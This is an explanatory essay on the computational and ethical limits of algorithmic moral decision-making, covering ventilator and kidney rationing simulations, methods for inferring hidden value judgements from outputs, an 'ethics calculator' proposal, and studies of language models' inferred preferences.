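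Exact calculation on arbitrary networks is NP-hard. If the complexity classes P and NP differ, as nearly all computer scientists assume, no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Long chains of decisions are even harder to plan when the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Finding the best policy is then generally infeasible even over a limited period. Over an unlimited period it is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

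Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". This holds for a machine that must find the exact best action in every possible situation. It is much less relevant to a robot beside a hole choosing among 30 options, and Stenseke points out that small or well-structured problems can be manageable.

The difficulty also affects approaches other than consequentialism. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) proves that determining whether there is a plan that satisfies all of an agent's values is PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be even harder. Simple rules can take much less computation to apply. Stenseke cites a result that checking a plan against certain duty-based principles takes time proportional to its size, while checking it against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. But somebody must first work out which rules are good, and that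 may take just as much computation.

### Is an approximation still consequentialist?

A robot that can't find the best action in time has to use an approximation. Some approximate methods guarantee a result within a certain distance of the best, but that distance can be large. In one of Stenseke's examples, the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation only 50. The designer has to decide whether half is acceptable, because an instruction to maximise the good sets no minimum. For many networks, even computing an approximation with such a guarantee is NP-hard.

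Some approximations also change the algorithm's aim, while others only introduce errors. A program that samples possible futures at random will make mistakes, but more computing power will reduce them, so it is still aiming at the best outcome. The Bristol engine's ten-second limit changes the aim, because it gives effects full weight for ten seconds and none afterwards. With a faster computer, the robot could test more actions, but under the same limit it would still ignore a harm in the eleventh second. The limit may have begun as a way to save time, but it now partly defines a good outcome for the robot.

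Other shortcuts avoid comparing outcomes at the moment of choice. Many consequentialists accept this because, like Bentham, they treat the theory as a standard for judging actions. Suppose the Bristol robot had picked one "human" at random and stayed with it until it was safe. If Winfield is right that there was always time to save one, the robot would have saved at least 33 of the 66 instead of 22, with far less calculation. By the consequentialist standard, this robot would have been better, although its designers would have done the consequentialist reasoning for it.

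## What do simulations of medical rationing rules reveal?

Doctors with too few ventilators can't calculate the consequences of every choice, so they are given official rules, which usually rank patients by a score for how ill they are. When researchers simulated such rules using real patients' records, ranking by score would have saved only slightly more lives than a lottery, and putting the youngest first would have saved the most. Similar simulations influenced American policy on donated kidneys, where a plan to gain more years of life would have moved transplants from older patients to younger ones.

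### Replaying a shortage

The experimenter takes the records of patients who received a ventilator, pretends that there were too few ventilators for all of them, and applies each rule to determine who goes without. The program gives patients who keep their ventilator their real outcome and counts the others as dead. Since everyone in the records had a ventilator, the experimenter doesn't have to guess how a patient would have fared with one.

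Bhavani, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation of Ventilator Allocation in Critically Ill Patients with COVID-19*, simulated rationing using the records of 998 patients from the Chicago area. Their program drew two patients at random, gave a single ventilator to the one the rule favoured, and continued until it had considered every patient. It repeated the whole process 1,000 times for each rule. Because some patients who were refused a ventilator might have survived, the researchers also ran the simulation assuming that 10 per cent would, and the results still held.

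In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) applied a similar method to 3,707 admissions in and around Rochester, New York, about a third of them with COVID-19. They also varied the size of the shortage.

Choosing within pairs makes the rules look more alike than ranking all patients together would. Suppose half the patients have high priority and half have low priority, with one ventilator for every two patients. A quarter of random pairs contain two low-priority patients, so high-priority patients get only three-quarters of the ventilators, whereas they would get all of them if everyone were ranked together.

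### Lives against life-years

A rationing rule can maximise either the number of lives saved or the years of life saved. Suppose a 30-year-old has a 50 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator and would then live another 50 years. A 70-year-old has an 80 per cent chance and would live another 15. Treating the older patient saves more lives on average, 0.8 against 0.5, but treating the younger one saves more life-years, 25 against 12. Treating the older patient would be better on both measures only if the younger one's chance of survival were below 24 per cent.

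Herington and colleagues tested whether this conflict arises across a whole population. They compared a lottery with five other rules, which broke ties at random:

- The age rule ranks patients by ten-year age bands.
- The severity rule uses the SOFA score, which runs from 0 to 24 and measures how badly six organ systems are failing.
- New York's rule sorts SOFA scores into three bands.
- Maryland's rule uses four bands and adds a penalty for illness likely to kill within a year.
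- Colorado's rule combines SOFA bands with a score for other illnesses that also counts age.

With one ventilator for every two patients, the rules saved these numbers of lives and life-years per 1,000 patients, over and above a lottery:

| Rule | Life-years | Lives, all patients | Lives, Black | Lives, Hispanic | Lives, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 3,419 | 29.1 | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 |
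| Colorado | 2,681 | 26.3 | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 |
| Severity | 842 | 16.6 | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 |
| New York | 409 | 13.1 | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| Maryland | 423 | 8.5 | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 |

Rules that saved more lives generally saved more life-years too, because younger patients were more likely to survive. About 90 per cent of patients aged 25 to 34 survived, compared with 60 per cent of those aged 75 to 84. The two aims conflict only when the younger patient is much sicker, which is too uncommon to noticeably affect the totals. This result applies only to the rules tested. A better predictor of survival would identify more of the older patients who were likely to live, and the two aims might then conflict more often.

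None of the rules predicted survival well. About 73 per cent of the patients survived in real life, so a rule that predicted survival perfectly would select a survivor in more than 92 per cent of pairs. It would save about 100 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, while the age rule saved 29 more.

New York's rule did poorly largely because it seldom distinguished between patients. About 86 per cent of them fell into its top band, so a lottery decided roughly three-quarters of pairs. Herington and colleagues point out that wide bands have a moral purpose, to treat clinically similar patients alike. In these simulations, the wide bands also led to more deaths.

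The published margins of error are very small, such as 28.9 to 29.3 for the age rule. They measure only the variation from the random pairings, and a different group of 3,707 patients could change the results by much more.

In Chicago, 34.7 per cent of patients survived when the youngest went first, 32.9 per cent under a severity rule and 31.1 per cent under a lottery. A rule that combined severity, other illnesses and age reached 33.5 per cent. The youngest-first rule had the highest overall survival rate of the four, but only 2.6 per cent of patients aged 80 or over survived under it, compared with 24 per cent under the lottery.

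Some ethicists would accept giving younger patients priority because they think people who have lived less have a stronger claim to treatment. A utilitarian would accept it only while treating the young is likely to do more good, and would put older patients first in an epidemic that mostly killed the young whether or not they had a ventilator.

### Taking ventilators away

Neither of these studies allowed doctors to move a ventilator from one patient to another. Under New York's guideline, doctors score each patient again after a trial period and may withdraw the ventilator so that another patient can use it. In *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2023) followed 674 patients day by day through the first COVID-19 surge and treated the hospital system as short of ventilators once 250 were in use.

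The simulated shortage lasted 15 days. About 164 patients went without a ventilator, including 154 who had theirs withdrawn and given to new patients. About 71 of those 154 had survived in real life, compared with about 53 of the 154 new patients who received the ventilators. The rule was intended to save the most lives but appeared to reduce the number of survivors, though chance could explain a difference of this size (p = 0.06).

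The 2015 guideline treats slow progress as a bad sign, but half of these patients needed a ventilator for 12 days or more. Nearly half of those who lost their ventilator in the simulation had been on it for at least a week and had a middling score or a low score that wasn't improving. About 61 per cent of them survived in real life.

Walsh and colleagues then split the lowest priority group by current SOFA score. More patients lost out, 188 instead of 164, but the number of these who would otherwise have survived fell from about 73 to 47. They tested this change on the same patients in whom they had found the fault, so it may work less well for other patients.

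Missing test results also gave some very sick patients the priority meant for those most likely to survive. The program scored any missing part of the SOFA score as normal, as hospitals do. About 31 per cent of the patients placed in the top group on the day they went onto a ventilator lacked at least three of the six parts. Only 20 per cent of these patients survived, compared with about 49 per cent of the rest of the top group.

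*Quantifying Utilitarian Outcomes to Inform Triage Ethics* (2022) also casts doubt on New York's rule. Its simulation of 807 COVID-19 patients compared a modified version of the rule with first come, first served. At the most severe shortage, survival was almost the same under the modified rule (28.5 per cent) as under first come, first served (28.1 per cent), and the modified rule did not reduce deaths at any less severe level.

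A larger comparison is under way. In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh and colleagues (2026) describe a platform that runs each of eight rules 10,000 times on the records of 2,365 patients. They plan to publish the results separately. They couldn't program some of the official criteria. One rule excludes patients with "advanced and irreversible immunocompromise", which they found no way to identify from the records. Doctors applying that rule in a crisis would have to interpret it themselves.

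### Who gains and who loses by race

In Rochester, the age rule helped Black and Hispanic patients most because they were on average eight to eleven years younger than white patients. New York's rule spread its benefits much more evenly. Herington and colleagues call choosing New York's rule for that reason "levelling down", making some people worse off for the sake of equality while doing little for anyone else.

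That description fits life-years better than lives. Switching from New York's rule to the age rule saves more life-years in all three groups, but it reduces the lives saved per 1,000 white patients from 13.5 to 4.4. In this study, the switch means about 25 fewer white survivors and about 70 more Black and Hispanic survivors. A utilitarian would still switch. Someone who applied maximin to the three groups would choose the age rule if they counted life-years but, by a narrow margin, the severity rule if they counted lives.

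The severity rule had the opposite effect on Black patients in Chicago. Their average SOFA score was 9.2, compared with 7.5 for white and Hispanic patients, so they got fewer ventilators. Under that rule, 29 per cent of Black patients survived, compared with 33 per cent of all patients. Under the lottery, survival did not differ significantly by race, so the score had exaggerated Black patients' risk of dying. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* reports the same pattern in another health system, where Black COVID-19 patients had higher scores but not significantly higher mortality.

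Results from one hospital region may therefore not hold in another. Herington and colleagues suspect that some sicker Black and Hispanic patients in their area went to a competing hospital system. *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* used real scores, and its result is closer to the Chicago one. Staff scored 498 adults during a surge in case rationing became necessary, and Black patients were nearly twice as likely as other patients to be in the lowest priority group.

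### When the prediction is accurate

A score that exaggerates one group's risk is faulty even by utilitarian standards, because it sends ventilators to people who are less likely to survive. An accurate score can produce a harder problem. Suppose 100 patients from a prosperous district each have an 80 per cent chance of surviving on a ventilator, while 100 from a district with poor health care each have a 60 per cent chance because of untreated illness. With 100 ventilators, a rule that ranks patients by their chances gives every ventilator to the prosperous district, saving 80 people there and nobody from the poorer district. A lottery would save 70 people on average, 30 of them from the poorer district.

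Defenders of triage reply that patients within a group differ, and that a lottery ignores those differences. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* argues that assessing patients individually is likely to save more disabled people than choosing at random.

This could happen in the example if half the patients from the poorer district had a 90 per cent chance of survival and half had 30 per cent, while the prosperous district was split evenly between 90 and 70 per cent. The averages would still be 60 and 80 per cent. The ventilators would now go to the 50 patients in each district with a 90 per cent chance, and 45 would survive in each. That is 15 more survivors in the poorer district than under a lottery.

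The reply therefore depends on how much patients vary within each group and how well the score detects that variation, both of which a replay can check. The reply held for Black patients in Rochester, where the severity rule saved 41 more per 1,000 than a lottery, but it apparently failed in Chicago.

Counting life-years adds another inequality. Herington and colleagues estimated each patient's remaining years from tables that differ by age, sex and race. Black Americans die younger on average, so saving a Black patient usually adds fewer years to the total than saving a white patient of the same age and sex. These estimates affected only how the study measured results, but a rule that ranked patients by them would make a group's shorter life expectancy a reason to refuse its members treatment.

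### Ranking kidney patients by years gained

The United States came close to ranking patients partly by life-years when it revised its rules for kidneys from dead donors. People with kidney failure can live for years on dialysis, in which a machine filters their blood, so a transplant's benefit is the extra time it brings. OPTN's *Kidney Allocation Concepts* (2008), published by the network that sets the country's transplant rules, proposed a measure called life years from transplant, or LYFT:

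LYFT = expected survival with this kidney − expected survival on dialysis

The estimates were median survival times, the time by which half of similar patients would have died. In OPTN's example, a 55-year-old with diabetes would live 7.6 years with a transplant and 4.0 on dialysis, a gain of 3.6 years.

The full score also multiplied each year on dialysis by 0.8, because patients report a lower quality of life. If the kidney lasted for life, the diabetic patient's score would rise to 7.6 − 0.8 × 4.0 = 4.4. This adjustment adds the most to the scores of people who would survive longest on dialysis, so it can change who ranks first. A healthier patient who would live 13 years with the kidney and 10 on dialysis would gain only 3 years, but would score 13 − 0.8 × 10 = 5.0 and overtake the diabetic patient.

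LYFT was one part of a larger formula:

Score = 0.8(1 − D) × LYFT + (0.2 + 0.8D) × T + 0.04C

D is the donor kidney's quality, from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst. T is the patient's years on dialysis so far, and C is the percentage of donors whose kidneys are incompatible with the patient's immune system. LYFT has a weight of 0.8 and T a weight of 0.2 for the best kidneys, while only T and C count for the worst.

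If one patient has a LYFT of 10 after one year on dialysis, another has a LYFT of 4 after six years, and C is the same for both, the first gets any kidney with D below about 0.43 and the second gets the rest. OPTN described LYFT as the measure of benefit and dialysis time as the measure of justice, so the formula sets a rate of exchange between benefit and justice.

OPTN's committee simulated more than 30 sets of rules. It predicted that the chosen one would gain 3,402 more life-years in its first year than the existing system, an increase of about 7 per cent. The simulation also predicted who would receive the kidneys:

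| Recipients | Share under existing rules | Share under proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–34 | 12.9% | 21.6% |
| Aged 50–64 | 37.8% | 29.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 12.2% | 8.5% |
| Aged 50 or over with diabetes | 20% | 12% |
| African American | 32.5% | 37.7% |
| White, non-Hispanic | 47.4% | 41.1% |

The table shows large losses for people over 50, although OPTN wrote that it had checked the proposal to ensure that no group benefited at another's expense. With a limited supply of kidneys, it is hardly possible to help one group without hurting another.

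Ranking patients mainly by LYFT gained the most life-years of any system the committee tried. The committee rejected it because it greatly reduced transplants for older patients and gave people no way to move up the list by waiting.

The predicted gain for African Americans probably came from the parts of the proposal that were not about efficiency. *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* cites evidence that a purely efficiency-based rule would give them lower priority, because their transplants fail more often. But the proposal also counted waiting time from the start of dialysis, for example, so patients whose doctors were slow to refer them no longer lost their place.

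### What the United States adopted

By 2011, the committee had a simpler plan. The best 20 per cent of kidneys would go to the 20 per cent of patients expected to survive longest after a transplant, and patients within 15 years of the donor's age would have priority for the rest (Medical Xpress, 2011). The chair told KFF Health News that the committee dropped age matching after the Department of Justice warned that it could be illegal age discrimination.

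The rules that took effect in December 2014 kept the first part. They also credited patients for time on dialysis before they joined the list and improved access for those who are hard to match, according to *Deceased Donor Renal Allograft Utility in Adult Single and Multi-organ Transplantation*. Waiting time remains the main basis for allocation, according to *Burden of excess mortality after implementation of the new kidney allocation system*.

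The 2014 rules match the best kidneys to patients by expected survival after a transplant, not by how many years the transplant would add. Suppose one patient would live 20 years with a transplant and 15 without, and another would live 14 with and 4 without. The first has the longer expected survival after a transplant, but the second would gain 10 years from it rather than 5.

The two measures often agree, because healthier patients also tend to gain more years. NBER's *Allocating Donor Kidneys to Maximize Years of Life Saved* reports that maximizing life-years would mean giving fewer transplants to sicker patients. It values the current system's advantage over random assignment at $3.5 billion a year, counting each life-year as $300,000. That is about 11,700 life-years, or a little under one for each of the roughly 13,000 recipients.

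### Newer organ simulations

Recent simulators reproduce a whole allocation system, with patients joining the waiting list, organs arriving and people's health changing as they wait. *The ETKidney simulator* (de Ferrante, Laguna Goya and colleagues, 2025) describes one built for Eurotransplant, a group of European countries that share organs. More than 10,000 people there are waiting for kidneys under rules that have changed little since the 1990s, partly because officials had no way to estimate the effects of a change in advance.

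Another team simulated Germany's part of the system using data on 19,517 transplants. After checking that the simulation closely reproduced what happened from 2006 to 2017, they removed Eurotransplant's separate programme for older patients. *A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* reports that younger adults' disadvantage in waiting time shrank and transplants survived slightly better overall, but older patients had less chance of getting one, the same trade-off as in the American proposal.

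In a liver transplant simulation, the outcome measure may favour one rule. *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation* compares a new rule with MELD, the score that puts the most urgent patients first, in 2,000 random groups of ten candidates. The outcome measure is how long the chosen patients live after their transplants. MELD is meant to prevent deaths on the waiting list, but this measure leaves out the nine patients in each group who were not chosen.

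Unlike the ventilator studies, heart simulations have to estimate how patients would have fared with a heart that went to somebody else. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) does this with statistical models of survival fitted to about 60,000 transplants and 120,000 periods on the waiting list. It tunes its allocation policies on records from January to March 2019 and tests them on the rest of that year. But the survival models used to score the policies were fitted to data from 1987 to 2022, which includes the test months.

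*Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* (2025) found that a policy did considerably better when it took patients' blood types into account instead of making the best match for each heart as it arrived. The paper warns that the objective it maximised may conflict with fairness between ethnic groups, or with fairness to patients who are compatible with few hearts. It suggests adding a maximin objective, which would make the outcome for the worst-off group as good as possible. The designers would then have to decide which groups to compare, and a policy that protected every ethnic group could still neglect the hard-to-match patients within each one.

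## How can hidden value judgements be read off the outputs?

An experimenter can infer an algorithm's value judgements by changing its options step by step and noting when its choice changes. The method doesn't require a readable formula, so researchers have also applied it to language models, which have none. But the values they infer from these models often depend on how they ask the question.

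### Flip points and exchange rates

Suppose a program decides where to send a rescue helicopter. One flight would prevent a death, and another would prevent n serious injuries. The program chooses the first flight when n is 7 and the second when n is 8. Its flip point, the value at which its choice changes, is between 7 and 8. The flip point gives the program's exchange rate, which is that one death is about as bad as seven or eight serious injuries.

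Larger numbers make the estimate more precise. If the program chooses to prevent ten deaths over 77 injuries, but 78 injuries over ten deaths, the rate is between 7.7 and 7.8 injuries per death. This assumes that the program gives ten deaths ten times the weight of one. If its choice for ten deaths switched at 50 injuries instead, the rate would depend on the numbers involved.

Flip points depend on a program's predictions as well as its values. A program that weighted a death at 15.5 injuries but expected half its attempts to save a life to fail would make the same choices as one that weighted a death at 7.75 injuries and expected every attempt to succeed. The experimenter can separate the two by fixing the chance of success in each test case.

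The same method can measure how an algorithm discounts the future. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of up to 60 months. Suppose a model starts to prefer the delayed sum at $2,000 when the delay is 12 months. If it uses a constant discount factor, the value of money halves every year, so it should switch at $32,000 when the delay is 60 months. If it discounts hyperbolically, steeply at first and then more gently, it could switch at only $6,000. The researchers tested many delays because one can't distinguish these patterns. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve.

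### Removing terms and counting who benefits

If the formula is available, the experimenter can delete one term at a time, rerun the same cases and see which choices change. Like other one-at-a-time tests, this can miss combined effects. Suppose one helicopter flight leads another by 4 points on deaths and 4 on injuries, and trails by 3 on fuel. If the experimenter deletes either the deaths term or the injuries term, the first flight still leads by 1, so neither term seems to matter. But deleting both reverses the choice. Recording changes in the scores as well as the choices would reveal that both terms matter, because each deletion cuts the lead from 5 points to 1.

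Counting results by group can reveal a preference that is not explicit in the algorithm's objective. Suppose 100 homes are at risk of flooding in each of two districts, and a flood-defence program with enough money to protect 100 homes protects every home in one district and none in the other. The count shows who benefits but not why, so the experimenter changes one detail at a time. If swapping the districts' names makes no difference but swapping their house prices reverses the choice, the program is probably measuring damage in money, which favours people with expensive homes.

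### Total or average welfare?

Another test is to score the same runs by a rival outcome measure. Suppose two simulated societies end as follows:

| | Society A | Society B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 300 |
| Welfare of each person | 8 | 4 |
| Total welfare | 800 | 1,200 |
| Average welfare | 8 | 4 |

B is better by total welfare and A is better by average welfare. An experimenter who reports only one of these figures takes a side in a long dispute about population ethics. By total welfare, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can rank highest, which the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. A million people with a welfare of 0.002 each would have a higher total than either society. The average can rise simply because unhappy members die, as in Sugarscape.

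A compromise is to count only each person's welfare above some critical level, c. Society A then scores 100(8 − c) and society B scores 300(4 − c). A is better if c is above 2 and B is better if c is below 2, so readers can see what they would have to believe to prefer either society. Sugarscape's measure of success counts only population, so it would favour B whatever the value of c.

The total also falls by the same amount whether someone with 40 good years left dies or someone who would have had 40 good years is never born. Most people think the death is much worse. An experimenter can test whether an algorithm also ranks the death as worse by making it choose between saving someone with 40 good years left and creating someone who would have 40.

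### What the tests find

The hidden judgements in the simulations described so far fall into five groups, and each needs a different test:

| Value judgement | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Add an affected individual and see whether the score changes | The Munich car planner counts a full minibus as one road user |
| How much the future counts | Delay a harm until the choice flips | The Bristol robot ignores any harm more than ten seconds away |
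| How one person's welfare compares with another's | Move the same gain from one person to another | Jeremy gives "very displeasurable" the same value for everybody |
| How much deaths and new lives count | Score the same runs with and without them | Average happiness in Sugarscape rises when an unhappy agent dies |
| Which options are missing | Add an option and run the case again | The Bristol robot could not commit itself to one rescue |

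Comparisons between people, like those between moral theories, have no agreed unit. A test can reveal the conversion rate a program uses, but not whether that rate is right. Missing options are the hardest to find because somebody has to think of them first.

### Sweeney's ethics calculator

Some designers work in the other direction, adjusting the weights until the outputs look right. Sean Sweeney has been using this method to build an "ethics calculator" meant to guide a future artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

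The calculator describes each option by the "value changes" it would cause, taken from a fixed list that includes deaths, pain, property damage, lies, harm to animals, and acts that go against someone's conscience. Each change has a formula for its weight, though many of the formulas are still placeholders. The calculator adds up the results to find the option that creates the most value. Sweeney defines value as whatever ultimately supports life and "positive" experiences. This is broadly utilitarian, but the calculator also gives weight to rights and to people's self-esteem.

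Counting the same consequence twice can change a recommendation. Suppose saving a life is worth 100 and requires breaking a promise worth 150. The calculator should recommend keeping the promise. But if it adds 100 for saving the life and also subtracts 100 for not saving it, the life counts for 200 and the calculator recommends breaking the promise. Sweeney noticed this danger and rewrote the list so that no entry was the opposite of another.

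Sweeney chose the weights by feel and plans to refine them by running many situations and looking for "crazy" recommendations, such as killing or imprisoning millions of members of an ethnic group to prevent future conflict, or banning people from having children because every life involves some suffering. Sweeney argues that people rarely notice inconsistencies in their own ethics, and that putting numbers on everything exposes them. A simpler AI could also use the calculator to check a more powerful one. Sweeney suspects that the weights can vary only within narrow limits before the results become absurd. Flip points could be used to test this.

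One reader of the proposal objected that the code was a set of hard-coded variables with suggestive names and nothing to connect them to reality. The program can weigh a lie against an injury, but a person must recognise that either has occurred. Sweeney replied that a future AI could make that connection itself.

Another reader guessed that a good calculator of human values would need terabytes of information, though a much rougher one might still be useful. The reader objected that the calculator counted masochistic pleasure as a loss, when many apparently sane people would disagree. Sweeney answered that the entry covers only pleasure that involves self-loathing. The reader also suggested comparing the weights with the damages that civil courts award for different harms. That would check the weights against something other than Sweeney's own intuitions, but Sweeney didn't expect the first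 version to match the courts' awards.

### Does tuning test the theory?

Judgements about the outputs can test the theory, but only if they are strict enough to rule something out. Suppose a death has a weight of 100 and deliberately killing someone has an extra weight of r. Killing one person to save n others then scores 100n − 100 − r. A designer who thinks it absurd to kill one person to save five must set r above 400. If the designer also thinks it absurd to let a million people die rather than kill one, r must be below about 100 million. Almost any weight between these limits satisfies both judgements, so they hardly test the theory.

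With a weighted sum, however, every such trade-off has a flip point. No finite value of r works for a designer who believes that no number of lives could justify the killing. Sweeney ran into this problem. With finite weights, the calculator would approve of torturing one person if that brought enough happy people into existence, and it would let one person die to spare a vast number of people a light pinch.

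Sweeney therefore proposed a "conscience calculator" with two main levels. The upper level, which includes murder, takes strict priority over the lower level, which includes lying. But driving a car carries a small risk of killing someone, so strict priority would forbid it. Sweeney allows benefits to outweigh such risks and has not yet worked out where the limit should be.

Tuning showed that the weighted sum couldn't reproduce Sweeney's judgements, but not that those judgements were right. A utilitarian might accept the conclusion about the pinches and reject the intuition against it, since people are bad at imagining very large numbers. As with the nursing-home formulas, if a designer adjusts a calculator whenever its output conflicts with their judgement, it ends up summarising their beliefs. Testing it on new cases would show whether the summary is accurate, but an accurate summary of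 one person's views may still be a poor guide to ethics.

The best reply comes from reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls. People can check a moral principle only against other principles and the judgements they hold after careful thought, so they should adjust principles and judgements until they fit together. On this view, copying considered judgements isn't a flaw, provided that the judgements are sometimes revised.

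Sweeney's treatment of distance shows how the conscience calculator differs from reflective equilibrium. In the calculator, failing to save someone nearby at little sacrifice to oneself is on the upper level, and failing to save someone far away is on the lower. Sweeney reports that the first would feel worse and adds that people tend to trust those who help the people in front of them. Someone using reflective equilibrium would examine that reason. If they found that distance doesn't matter in itself, they would revise the feeling instead of adding a term for it.

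A designer could make this process visible by recording each conflict between a weight and a judgement, which one they changed, and why. The record still wouldn't settle disagreements between careful people who reach different equilibria, or expose a prejudice that is consistent with everything else a person believes.

### Inferring values from a language model's choices

Nobody sets the moral weights of an ordinary language model, but researchers can still make it choose. Mazeika and colleagues gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a kayak or a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders, usually asked each question ten times, and fitted utilities to the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility varies around an average, μ, with variance σ². The probability of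 choosing x over y is:

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ turns the gap between the averages into a probability. With no gap, the probability is 50 per cent, and with a gap equal to the square root, it is about 84 per cent.

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. The largest models' preferences also formed a cycle (x over y, y over z and z over x) less than 1 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for choices made by tossing a coin.

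To find exchange rates, the researchers varied the number of lives at stake in each country and fitted the curve U = a ln N + b, where U is utility and N is the number of lives. They concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and ten Christian lives for one atheist life.

Such ratios can make a weak preference look strong. On this curve, multiplying the number of lives by ten adds only 2.3a to the utility. Suppose a is 0.1 for both countries, so the model barely responds to the number of lives, and every variance is 1. A utility gap of 0.23 is then enough to produce a ten-to-one exchange rate. With that gap, the model would choose the favoured country only about 56 per cent of the time when offered equal numbers of lives.

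### Are the inferred values stable?

GPT-4o's preferences between countries disappeared when it had a neutral option. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested its preferences between the same countries on two rating scales. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no midpoint, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale.

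The neutral answers could mean that GPT-4o really is indifferent, or that training made it give the acceptable answer when one is available. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also found that an indifferent model often answers "A" whichever outcome comes first, and that averaging over both orders turns this into an even split. But averaging can't remove a slight preference that appears only because the model had to choose.

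The researchers' own checks are somewhat reassuring. Translating the questions, adding typing errors or relabelling the options barely changed the utilities, but all of these checks kept the forced choice. Rewording the question, however, made GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and religions much weaker, and one of the researchers has since reported that letting models reason before they answer brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

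Another test is whether the preferences affect anything else the model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, and these utilities correctly predicted about 94 per cent of further choices. Each model was then given writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Judges who didn't know about the outcomes compared the pieces.

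Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly won 51.2 per cent of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The judges could detect real differences in quality, since work done under an instruction to try harder won 76.8 per cent. The models did worse work when the outcome was clearly harmful, so they did not ignore outcomes altogether.

The experiment is good evidence that the rankings don't work like human desires. It is less reassuring about a model that allocates resources, because the researchers inferred the rankings from the same kind of choice that such a model makes.

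Other studies also find that the inferred values don't carry over well. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) found that coherent preferences were rare when the trade-offs concerned AI systems themselves. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' average numerical judgements were not self-consistent when tested against one stable utility measured in dollars. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used models' answers to questions to predict their choices in the last round of several games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the models' own payoffs.

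### Language models as allocators

A simulation can reveal more than isolated questions because the model's earlier choices affect the situations it faces later. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models distribute work among 12 smaller ones. Each of the 63 simulations contained 50 questions in mathematics or general knowledge. The allocating model gave each question to one smaller model and passed it to another if the first answer was wrong.

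The researchers measured efficiency by the number of correct answers relative to their cost, which depended on their length. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so that equal shares of work score 1. The overall score multiplies the two. They also tested simple rules:

| Allocator | Fairness | Efficiency | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (1st of 20) | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
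| Kimi-K2 (3rd) | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (4th) | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 |
| GPT-5-High (20th) | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: one of the most efficient so far | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Kimi-K2 was the fairest model, Hunyuan-TurboS the most efficient and DeepSeek-V3-0324 the best overall, so the winner depends on the measure. Choosing at random beat 15 of the 20 models on the overall score, and the other two rules in the table beat all 20.

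Multiplying the measures fixes the trade-off between them, so halving fairness is acceptable only if efficiency at least doubles. Raising fairness to a power k before multiplying would put the rule that favours efficient recipients ahead of the one that equalises tasks for any k below about 0.85. The published formula uses k = 1, so a relatively small reduction in the weight given to fairness would reverse the ranking of these two rules.

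Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian orientation, but their own definitions don't support this. They treat tasks as welfare because a task stands for an opportunity to work. Moving a task from one recipient to another may change efficiency, which measures output, but it leaves total welfare unchanged, so a utilitarian would have no reason to concentrate the tasks.

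The models weren't very good at maximising output either. GPT-5-High distributed tasks least equally of all 20 models and was also the second least efficient. Shi and colleagues found that several leading models relied more on recipients' initial ratings than on their actual results. This is a prediction error and is weak evidence about the models' values. The set-up may have encouraged this error by showing the allocators only the three most recent turns, too few to judge 12 recipients.

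The results also depended on the prompt, so they reflect a model's instructions as well as its values. When DeepSeek-V3 could write only one sentence before choosing, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness by 0.08 on average across ten models and lowered efficiency by about 6 points.

### Who gets the kidney?

Language models tend to give the same answer each time they are asked who should receive a scarce kidney, a question on which people often disagree. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave models choices that people had made in earlier studies. By the time they presented the work at a conference in June 2026, most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o, were well behind the best available.

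In the first experiment, each model chose between two patients in 14 cases and went through the set 60 times. The patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependants. About 17 per cent of people's answers went against the majority, while the models departed from their own usual choice in 0.2 to 6.2 per cent of answers. The human figure reflects disagreement among many people, whereas the model figures reflect variation within a single model. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that a hospital might put every case to the same model, which would hide that disagreement.

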